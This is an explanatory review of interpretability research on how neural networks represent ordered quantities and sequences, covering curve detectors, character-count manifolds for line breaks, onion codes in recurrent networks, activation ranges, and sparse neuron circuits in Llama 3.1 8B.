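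The researchers measured how each neuron's activation changed with a curve's orientation. The tuning curves were roughly bell-shaped, and as one neuron's activation fell, another's rose. The researchers drew artificial curves to vary orientation and radius separately. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The preferred orientation stayed the same across colours, brightness levels and a wide range of radii.

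The drawings also showed why an angle read from these neurons would be imprecise. A tight arc contains more orientations than a gentle one, so it excites a neuron over a wider range of angles. Barely visible changes to a drawing could also shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, which would change any angle calculated from that neuron and its neighbour.

Weak activations were harder to interpret than strong ones. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by eye without seeing how strongly they activated a curve neuron. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that neuron's total activity. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and some images labelled "unrelated" contained faint curves that the labeller had missed.

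*Curve Circuits* (2021) supports the main interpretation in another way. It describes curve neurons that its authors built by hand, using what they had learned from InceptionV1's weights. These artificial neurons responded much like InceptionV1's own across a range of radii and orientations.

When the researchers plotted the ten tuning curves around a circle, they found two large gaps and some smaller ones. Curves at those orientations activated none of the ten neurons strongly. "Double curve" neurons, also in layer 3b, partly explain the gaps because they help to fill them. Each responds to two very different orientations, so its activation alone doesn't show which one is present.

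Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of layer 3b where the curve neurons are concentrated. Some dictionary features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons' orientations. The layer already represented these orientations in combinations of neurons, so a search through single neurons could not find them.

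The dictionary split one double curve neuron mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and the single features' maximum activations rose. If the two curves usually appeared together, a stronger penalty should have favoured the double feature, so the result suggests they usually appear apart. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples instead of a systematic count.

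### Ten features for 150 positions

Language models learn from many texts with a fixed line width, such as emails, source code and court rulings. To predict where a line ends, a model needs to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word, although its tokens come without character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from prose texts and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

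The researchers searched a dictionary of 10 million features for ones whose activation depended on the character count, the number of characters since the last line break. The dictionary came from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten features had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Together they covered counts up to 150, with two or three active at a time. These are dictionary features, so the finding does not mean that Claude has ten counting neurons.

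In one test sentence, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line is 42 characters long after "also called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should break the line. At the word "called", two position features were active, with ranges of about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. The second was active at 42, slightly below its range, so these ranges are approximate.

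Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, brain cells that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Features for higher counts also cover wider ranges, much as animals distinguish large numbers less precisely than small ones. Unlike place cells, which are physical units, the features depend on the dictionary used, and another dictionary could divide the same line of text differently.

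Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count in much the same way, which is closer agreement than many dictionary features show. Even so, the number of features isn't fixed. The researchers found three that covered roughly the same interval, from 20 to 45 characters. One responded at all line widths, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

Reading the passages that most activate a dictionary feature, the usual way to interpret it, did not work well here. Dozens of features seemed related to line breaks, and the differences between them became clear only when the researchers measured them on text with known character counts.

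### A curve that looks like a line to a probe

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the residual stream directly. They averaged its activations after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages form a curve resembling a helix, and in the other three they follow a more complicated twist.

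The ten features and the curve describe the same representation. Each feature's direction points to a place near the curve, and a mixture of two neighbouring features gives a point between them. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

A linear probe trained on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so one weighted sum of the activations accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count. This result is consistent with the counts lying along a straight line, but doesn't prove it.

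But counts evenly spaced along a semicircle give the same score. If their angles θ run from 0 to 180 degrees and their coordinates are (cos θ, sin θ), the best linear probe uses only cos θ and has an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. The fit is close because cos θ falls steadily from one end of the semicircle to the other.

The probe misses the detail in the second coordinate. All neighbouring counts are equally far apart on the semicircle, but with 150 counts, cos θ differs by only 0.0002 between the first two, compared with 0.02 between two neighbours in the middle. A probe with a high R² can also make errors that matter for the task. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits.

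### What the extra dimensions are for

A curve separates neighbouring counts better than a straight line. Spacing 150 counts far enough apart on a line would require very long vectors for the highest counts, and normalisation would then remove most of the differences in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions.

A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width, which Claude represents on a similar curve. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, make this comparison by rotating one curve relative to the other. If each character corresponded to 2 degrees on a circle, a count of 42 would lie at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. A head that rotated the counts by 16 degrees would line up the two vectors, so the cosine of the angle between them would be 1, its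 maximum. The same rotation would line up a count of 92 with a width of 100. The head would therefore respond most strongly when eight characters remain, whatever the width.

The head could not do this if the positions lay on two straight lines, because it could only multiply them. A count of 42 on a 50-character line of text would give 2,100, and a count of 60 on a 100-character line would give 6,000, even though the first has 8 characters left and the second has 40.

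Claude uses several of these heads, each with a different offset. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so it is as ambiguous as a single unit with a bell-shaped tuning curve. The outputs of other heads change most where this head's output changes least, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the values in the range.

Attention heads also build the curve for the character count. The important heads in the first layer each contribute a nearly straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added. An estimate from five of these heads had an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads from the first two layers raised it to 0.97.

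### Why the curve ripples

Ideally, the vector for 60 characters would resemble those for 59 and 61 and be at right angles to the one for 100. That is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions, but in six dimensions the vectors for some distant counts must overlap.

The effect is simplest to calculate if the counts lie on a circle. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps only the broadest waves in the ideal pattern of similarity, which are a constant, a wave that repeats once around the circle and a wave that repeats twice. If all five dimensions have equal weight, two counts separated by an angle d have a cosine similarity of

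(1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5

The similarity between two points on the curve is 1 when the angle d between them is zero and falls to 0 at 72 degrees. It reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues found the same alternation in Claude and call it ringing. The curve has to ripple to produce these similarities.

Ringing is a form of interference, since a detector for one count also responds to some distant counts. It has little effect on the comparison with the line width, because attention gives most of its weight to the strongest match.

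The researchers got similar ripples from a simulation that involved no language. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest. Ripples are therefore to be expected whenever many ordered values share a few dimensions, and they reveal little about how a model counts.

### Moving the line break

To test whether Claude uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the curve's dimensions from an early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random dimensions.

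They then changed the count in the "aluminum" sentence by activation patching. In three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count. They made a matching change at the previous word to keep the two positions consistent. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They had taken these dimensions from average activations, without training them to have an effect, so an accidental pathway like the one in Makelov and colleagues' copying network is a less likely explanation.

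The researchers also used this mechanism to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" sentence without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to the marker, which disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character insertions they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect were mostly symbols used in code.

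### The same curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat these experiments on it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same structure in open models, using 1,000 documents with lines of up to 150 characters.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | R² of the probe | Variance of the averages in three dimensions |
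|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In most of these models, the averages form a smooth curve ordered by count. The best layers come later than in Claude, where the signal was already strong after the first layer. In Llama and Gemma-2, T-Tech also found dictionary features with hill-shaped tuning curves. The peaks of the 20 most variable features spanned almost the whole line. Automatically written descriptions of the features often missed that they were tuned to character count.

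GPT-2 was the clear failure, and its size doesn't explain why. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7% of the line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suspects the training data made the difference.

In Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-2, the curve would complete a full turn in about 155 characters, close to the test's line length of 150 characters. The number of turns may therefore depend partly on the range of counts the researchers chose.

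In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found a helix in Llama-3.1-8B, where three dimensions captured 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Removing those dimensions greatly increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random ones had little or no effect. The researchers then trained the model to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without giving it the correct positions of the breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

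Copying only the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The helix matters for placing line breaks, but most of the improvement came from other changes made during training. A simple geometric description can therefore be correct and still leave out much of what determines the model's performance.

The units that cover the line may sometimes be neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined Gemma 3 4B with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce what an MLP layer computes. They wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* into lines and selected the eight features at layer 20 with the cleanest peaks. Seven of these features each had a tuning curve close to that of a single neuron. For the eighth, no neuron had similar weights.

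That result comes from a selected group. Under a much looser definition of a peak, 142 features across all layers qualified, and only 27 of them matched a neuron's weights. The curve in this model becomes a smooth spiral only around layers 18 to 22, but the count's dimensions had more effect on line breaks in the first few layers. Removing the neurons with clear peaks reduced the accuracy of line breaks only slightly. The late neurons may therefore make the count easy to see without being the main cause of the line breaks.

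Bhalla, Fel, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, explain why such curves are easy to overlook in a dictionary. A dictionary can represent a curve with a small group of features that together span all its dimensions, or with features that each cover one stretch of it, as in Claude. In practice, they found fragmented mixtures of the two, in which a single feature rarely reveals the curve, so they recommend searching for groups of related features.

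In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen report that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses a related mechanism when it has to write a sentence with a fixed number of words, comparing its current position with the goal length. The geometry matches what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude, and the same mechanism is active when the model has to infer the goal length from context. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on line breaks and found that the counting curve emerged abruptly, at the same time as the model began to place breaks accurately.

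### Where other quantities differ

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value of an ordered quantity, as Gurnee and colleagues had done, and trained probes to predict the value on new examples.

| Quantity | Dimensions needed for 90% of the variance | Best probe score in each model |
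|---|---|---|
| Column of a table | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Row of a table | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar count table columns and bracket depth as successes because a single dimension accounts for most of the variance. This is weaker support than it seems, partly because averages that vary almost entirely along one dimension lie close to a straight line, unlike the curve in Claude. In one Gemma model, the averages for bracket depths from 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction and only depth 0 stands apart, so the main dimension may largely separate "no brackets" from "some brackets". The bracket probes were also at least 99% accurate on their training examples but much less accurate on new ones. The dictionaries for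 the Gemma models give more convincing evidence, because some of their features peak at particular depths.

The clearest failure was the order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary text, where the averages showed no consistent order. Many of the most relevant dictionary features had sharp peaks, but none of the top 20 rose or fell steadily with magnitude. For all five quantities, replacing the three main dimensions with those from another example made the probes much worse. This shows that the information is concentrated in those dimensions, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the replacement would change the models' own predictions.

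Numbers do have an orderly representation before the model processes any context. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues report in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that the input vectors for numbers follow wave-like patterns that are almost identical across families of models. Bassi and Tomar instead studied numbers in running text, which they grouped by order of magnitude. A model can represent numbers systematically without arranging them in the categories that researchers test.

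Ordered concepts don't seem to share a general scale either. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined three kinds of ordered concept in a pretrained language model. Size adjectives had the clearest order, with words for "small" at one end and "enormous" and "gigantic" at the other. Each kind of concept occupied its own set of dimensions, so a direction that orders sizes can't be used to read the order of another concept.

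## Codes in which the strength of activation carries the meaning

In the ratio codes described so far, the proportions between activations identify a concept, and their overall size gives only its strength. For something that does not come in degrees, such as a named person, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets strength as roughly how much evidence the input gives for that feature. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks represent features as directions. But in some small recurrent networks, the same proportions can stand for different things depending on the overall size of the activations.

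### A sequence stored in layers

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single vector, its state. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) studied GRUs, recurrent networks with learned gates that control how much each new token changes each number in the state. Each network read one to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, then had to repeat them in order, receiving each token it produced as its next input. The smallest networks, with 48 numbers in their state, repeated 95% of sequences exactly, and those with 128 or more made almost no errors.

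The smallest networks turned out to store each position at its own scale. A toy model in the paper shows the principle. It multiplies the first token's vector by 1, the second's by 0.4, the third's by 0.16 and so on, and adds the results. If token A is (1, 0) and token B is (0, 1), the eight possible sequences of three tokens give these states:

| Sequence | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
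| AAA | 1.56 | 0 |
| AAB | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| ABA | 1.16 | 0.4 |
| ABB | 1 | 0.56 |
| BAA | 0.56 | 1 |
| BAB | 0.4 | 1.16 |
| BBA | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| BBB | 0 | 1.56 |

To read ABA, the network picks the token with the larger activation, which is A. It then subtracts A at scale 1, leaving (0.16, 0.4), so the next token is B. Subtracting B at scale 0.4 leaves (0.16, 0), which gives the final A. This works because the scales of all later tokens add up to less than 0.67, so they can't outweigh the first. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time.

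The vectors for an A in first position and an A in third position point in the same direction and differ only in length. The sequences A, AA and AAA give (1, 0), (1.4, 0) and (1.56, 0), and normalising these vectors would make them identical.

A linear probe can read only the outermost layer, which is the first token. The two activations in the table always add up to 1.56, so any weighted sum of them ranks the sequences in the order shown or in reverse. A single threshold separates the four sequences that start with A from the four that start with B. The best threshold for the second token classifies six of the eight sequences correctly, and the best for the third token only five.

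### Changing one token

Csordás and colleagues first expected each position to have its own set of directions. To test this, they trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced a position's dimensions with values from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the new token there. They also tried a version in which the dimensions store pairs of neighbouring tokens.

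When both failed on the smallest networks, the researchers looked at the gates. In a network with a state of 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. In a network with a state of 1,024 numbers, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which gave each position its own part of the state.

The researchers used this to design an intervention based on magnitude. They learned a vector for each token and a set of scales for each position. To replace a token, they subtracted its vector from the new token's vector, multiplied the result by the scales for that position, and added it to the state. In the toy example, replacing the B in ABA with A means adding 0.4 × (A − B), or (0.4, −0.4), which gives (1.56, 0), the state for AAA.

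| Numbers in the state | Directions for single tokens | Directions for pairs | Scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The percentages show how often each intervention worked. The single-token test was harder than the others because it replaced about half the positions at once. The magnitude-based intervention also works on large networks that do have separate directions, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code.

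A control experiment with networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating makes the case much stronger. With 64 numbers in the state, these networks also solved the task, but in them the direction-based intervention on pairs worked 95% of the time and the magnitude-based one 41%. The direction-based method can therefore find directions in a network this small when they exist.

The control also casts doubt on one explanation for the onion code. Csordás and colleagues argue that a small state has too little room for a direction for every token in every position, since that would take 270 directions and the onion code needs only 30. Yet the control networks worked using directions in the same 64 dimensions. Lack of room may favour the onion code, but the network also needs a way to remove each token after reading it, and it can do this when it receives its own outputs.

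A nonlinear probe does not solve the problem. On the original networks with 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and a small nonlinear network recovered 4%. A probe that subtracted each token before reading the next recovered 97%.

The code suits sequences that a network reads back in order or in reverse, but not memory it must consult at any point. Another limit is that the scales shrink quickly, to about 0.0007 by the ninth token in the toy model. The trained networks still worked with 16-bit numbers, possibly because many units stored the same information.

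### Ranges within one neuron

A single neuron could also represent different concepts at different strengths, with a low activation standing for one concept and a high activation for another. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in Llama-3.2-3B and in fine-tuned versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. The concepts were the labels of five text-classification datasets: positive and negative for two sets of reviews, four news topics, six emotions, and the 14 categories of DBPedia, such as "company". The paper's "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are partly a matter of convention.

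For each concept, a coordinate's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Haider and colleagues defined the concept's range as the average plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which covers almost 99% of a normal distribution. They compared two ways of erasing a concept from the second-to-last layer. The first set the chosen coordinates to zero for every input, and the second zeroed a coordinate only when its activation fell within the concept's range. They chose 30% of the coordinates in Llama and 50% in GPT-2.

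The next table shows how much the distributions overlapped and how many percentage points accuracy fell with each method. In the last two columns, the first number is for zeroing the whole coordinate and the second for zeroing only the range.

| Model and dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% | Loss on the target concept | Loss on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 23% of pairs | 24% of pairs | 87 / 85 | 16 / 6 |
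| GPT-2, emotions | 22% | 26% | 74 / 74 | 10 / 4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 67% | 9% | 81 / 78 | 15 / 2 |
| Llama, news | 18% | 28% | 93 / 94 | 66 / 48 |
| Llama, emotions | 4% | 42% | 80 / 80 | 70 / 59 |
| Llama, DBPedia | 27% | 24% | 99 / 99 | 91 / 66 |

The paper's abstract describes the overlap as minimal, which fits GPT-2 on DBPedia but not Llama. For emotions in Llama, about three quarters of the comparisons overlapped by more than half. Zeroing only the range was consistently less harmful than zeroing whole coordinates, but in Llama the other concepts' scores still fell by 48 to 66 points. Zeroing only the range also did much less damage to general language ability. Llama's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 7.0 to about 8, compared with about 12 when whole coordinates were zeroed.

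Some of this advantage comes simply from the range method leaving more activations unchanged. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations would show how much the ranges themselves contribute.

Separate ranges are also compatible with a ratio code. If P always appears at (3, 1) and Q at (1, 3), the first neuron has a different range for each concept, even though the proportions identify them. The two accounts differ when the strength changes: at a third of its usual strength, P puts the first neuron in Q's range, but the 3:1 proportion still identifies P. Setting activations to zero doesn't distinguish the two accounts, so these results are much weaker evidence against a directional account than the recurrent networks are.

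### From 14 concepts to thousands

Activation ranges that are separate for a few concepts may overlap when there are thousands. Each range is five standard deviations wide, so the averages of 14 non-overlapping ranges must span at least 65 standard deviations, and the averages of 1,000 must span almost 5,000. If the averages are closer together, the ranges soon stop being selective. For example, if two concepts have the same spread and their averages are two standard deviations apart, 69% of one concept's activations fall within the other's range.

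The largest comparison in the paper pools the 24 news, emotion and DBPedia labels. In Llama, the share of pairs with less than 25% overlap rose to 43%. Many of the added pairs come from different datasets, where the texts and tasks differ as well as the concepts, so the increase may not show that adding concepts does no harm.

Each news article in the datasets has only one label, which also avoids a problem that arises in ordinary text. A language model may have to represent business, technology and sadness at the same time, and their combined effect on a neuron could put its activation in the range for sport.

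Combining neurons removes the shortage of ranges, but the pattern across neurons then identifies the concept, so the code is an ordinary distributed code. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that ranges can't fully separate the concepts that share a neuron.

### What probes and dictionaries would miss

A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the toy model's states perfectly without making the order of the tokens clear. With one entry for A and one for B, it would represent ABA as A at 1.16 and B at 0.4. Both entries would be active for six of the eight sequences, so these six can't be told apart by which entries are active. To recover the order of ABA, one has to know the scales and split 1.16 into 1 and 0.16.

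Steering would be misleading too, because adding a larger multiple of a direction can change a different token. In the toy model, adding 0.4 × (A − B) to BBA changes the second token and gives BAA, while adding 1 × (A − B) changes the first and gives ABA. Researchers usually expect a larger multiple to have a stronger effect of the same kind.

Even in ordinary dictionaries, how strongly an entry activates can affect how to interpret it, as the weak and often mistaken activations of the Arabic-script entry showed. Haider and colleagues tested this on a dictionary of about 65,000 entries for Gemma-2-2B. Setting the chosen entries to zero raised perplexity by 6.2, but doing so only when their activations fell within the target concept's range raised it by 0.3. This comparison calls for the same caution as before, because the second method changes fewer activations.

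A linear probe can fail even when the code is linear, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The onion code has a similar feature, the next token to be repeated, which is easy to read at every step. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend stating the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim of linearity, and testing separately whether the model uses the representation.

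### Are such codes rare in large language models?

Onion codes are probably rare in transformers. The larger GRUs used separate directions for each position, and a transformer's attention can look up earlier tokens without storing them all in one state. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that repeated normalisation may make models more likely to use directions, though it also calls the claim that all features are linear "almost certainly false". Normalisation would not rule out every onion code, however, because it preserves the ratios in the table above, which are different for all eight sequences.

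Later work has found few magnitude codes. Lee and colleagues' survey lists the GRU case as its only example. The nonlinear codes the survey lists for language models are mostly circles, such as those for days of the week, and spirals for numbers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined attention heads that write a token's position into the residual stream. The magnitude of their output correlated only weakly with position (at most 0.31), and position instead followed a smooth curve in two dimensions.

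Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) tested a more drastic change in *Codebook Features*. They replaced each attention head's output with the sum of the eight closest vectors from a learned list, measuring closeness by cosine similarity, which ignores the output's strength. After further training, a model with 410 million parameters predicted 46.7% of next tokens correctly, compared with 50.5% without the restriction. The model could do without much of the information in those strengths, but its accuracy fell to that of an unrestricted model with 160 million parameters. The restriction also removed information other than strength, and the further training gave the model a chance to adapt.

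The length of the whole activation vector matters in some models. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) rotated or rescaled the vectors in Pythia-410M, moving them the same distance in both cases. At the smallest distance, rotation increased the prediction loss 43 times as much as rescaling. But in a test of subject–verb agreement at a larger distance, rescaling lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and rotation by less than 2. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling increased the loss about five times as much as rotation at small distances, possibly because rescaling the residual stream changes its size relative to what later layers add. Neither result shows whether a model stores different concepts at different scales along the same direction.

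The lack of examples is also weak evidence that these codes are rare, because the most common methods look only for directions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that fitting many features into a limited residual stream could produce similar codes in large models. But Garg and colleagues show that linear codes can hold far more features than there are neurons, so limited space alone doesn't force a model to use magnitude.

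State-space models are a more likely place to find onion codes, because they carry information forward in a recurrent state, as GRUs do. *Retrievit* (2026) found that models with state-space layers arrange their learned vectors for position tokens along a spiral. This does not show how the recurrent state stores a sequence.

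## Neuron circuits in Llama: how few neurons an answer needs

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many neurons a circuit needs. A circuit consists of the parts of a network that together carry out a particular task. They were testing the assumption that any computation involves too many neurons to follow, which has led much of the work on language models since 2023 to replace neurons with dictionary features.

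### Singular or plural

The main task was subject–verb agreement. The model should score "are" higher than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". In harder versions, other words come between the subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on another 40 pairs. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

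To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and let the rest of the model run. Faithfulness is the share of the gap that survives:

faithfulness = (C − E) / (M − E)

M is the gap in the intact model, C is the gap when only the circuit's neurons can vary, and E is the gap when every neuron is fixed. Completeness uses the same formula, except that C is the gap when the circuit's neurons are fixed and all the others can vary. A low completeness is good, despite the name, and a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

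Suppose the gap is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every neuron fixed. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If fixing the circuit leaves a gap of 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. Completeness matters because a model may have two sets of neurons that do the same job, in which case one set could be perfectly faithful even though removing it would change little.

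### Activations and outputs

Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. A weight matrix combines their activations into 4,096 outputs, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies usually treated these outputs as the "neurons" when comparing neurons with dictionary features. Arora and colleagues used the activations from before this step, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs.

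A neuron that responds to plural nouns, for example, would carry its signal as a single number before the mixing step. The mixing step multiplies that number by 4,096 weights and adds the results to all the outputs, where they merge with the contributions of every other active neuron. A circuit built from outputs therefore needs a great many of them to preserve what one neuron carried. The researchers hypothesize that the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs do not. Their measurements fit this hypothesis, since estimated effects on the verb varied much more among activations than among outputs and had more extreme values, so fewer activations added up to the same total.

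### Scoring the neurons

Nobody can test every possible set of neurons, so the researchers estimated each neuron's effect and kept the highest-scoring ones. Their first method, integrated gradients, takes the change in a neuron's activation between the singular and the plural sentence. It multiplies this change by the average slope of the verb gap as the activation moves from one value to the other. With these scores, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features.

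Multiplying an input by a function's slope can misstate the input's contribution when the function is curved. Llama uses SiLU instead of ReLU, and SiLU multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −1.28 the output is −0.28, but the slope is zero because the curve is at its lowest point, so this method would assign the input a contribution of zero.

The second method, RelP, holds the factor at its current value of 0.22, so −1.28 × 0.22 gives the correct contribution. It also holds normalisation factors and attention weights at their current values. A Llama neuron's activation is a product of two sums, one of which passes through SiLU, and this can lead to double counting. If the two factors are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but multiplying each factor by its slope gives 6 for each, or 12 in total, so RelP halves these amounts. RelP uses these simplifications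 only to choose the neurons, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, on a par with the best dictionary features. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The count overstates the number of distinct neurons, because a neuron that matters at two different words counts twice.

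The 200 neurons account only for the choice between two verb forms. Attention keeps running, and the neurons held fixed still supply whatever the test sentences have in common. Preserving a model's whole prediction takes far more neurons, at least a fifth of the total for each piece of text in the Gemma 3 models mentioned earlier. The circuit is also less sparse when measured in connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

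### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The second case requires two steps of reasoning. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic had traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with dictionary features. Arora and colleagues looked for them in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

They excluded 12 neurons that are active on almost any input, and their method then selected 257 for this question. They picked 23 of these with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had found the same categories in Claude.

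The researchers then multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group, one of the six, made the model name the capital of another state.

One neuron in layer 23 had a surprisingly large influence. According to its automatically generated description, it activates on the word "is" in references to state capitals. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. On most of them, this alone could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

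The steering is good evidence that these neurons affect the answer, but the six-step explanation is weaker evidence about how the model works as a whole. The 23 neurons make up less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because they were easy to describe.

### What a small circuit does not prove

A neuron can be important to a task without being devoted to it. The automatic descriptions of the two "Dallas" neurons mention mainly Houston in one case and various places in Texas in the other, so neither identifies Dallas by itself. In a circuit for the "secretaries" sentences, the neuron with the highest score is positive for the English "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. (Because each activation is a product, a Llama neuron can be strongly active in either direction.)

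Addition gives an even clearer example. The researchers ran 10,000 sums and looked for neurons whose contribution separated sums ending in a particular digit from all others. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron that did this well. A neuron in layer 21 picked out sums ending in 1 almost perfectly, though it is described as responding to the word "and" before lists. The description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years and US presidents. As a check, the researchers also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which is of little use in base-10 addition, and found none.

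Either the descriptions are poor or the neurons have several roles. Both explanations undermine the idea that one can read a circuit by looking up what each neuron means. Arora and colleagues show that a few hundred neurons are enough for these tasks, but every one of those neurons could still be polysemantic. Similarly, in the network with eight Boolean clauses, six neurons computed a clause, and one of them served four clauses.

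Whether neurons have consistent meanings is a separate question, which Shabalin and Piotrowski tested on Gemma 3 4B. When they looked only at the strongest activations and separated positive from negative ones, neurons were about as consistent as the features of a transcoder, a dictionary that imitates an MLP layer. Over the full range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. The model had no neuron dedicated to the colour red. To translate the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 that represent the concept only together, like the three neurons for "social security".

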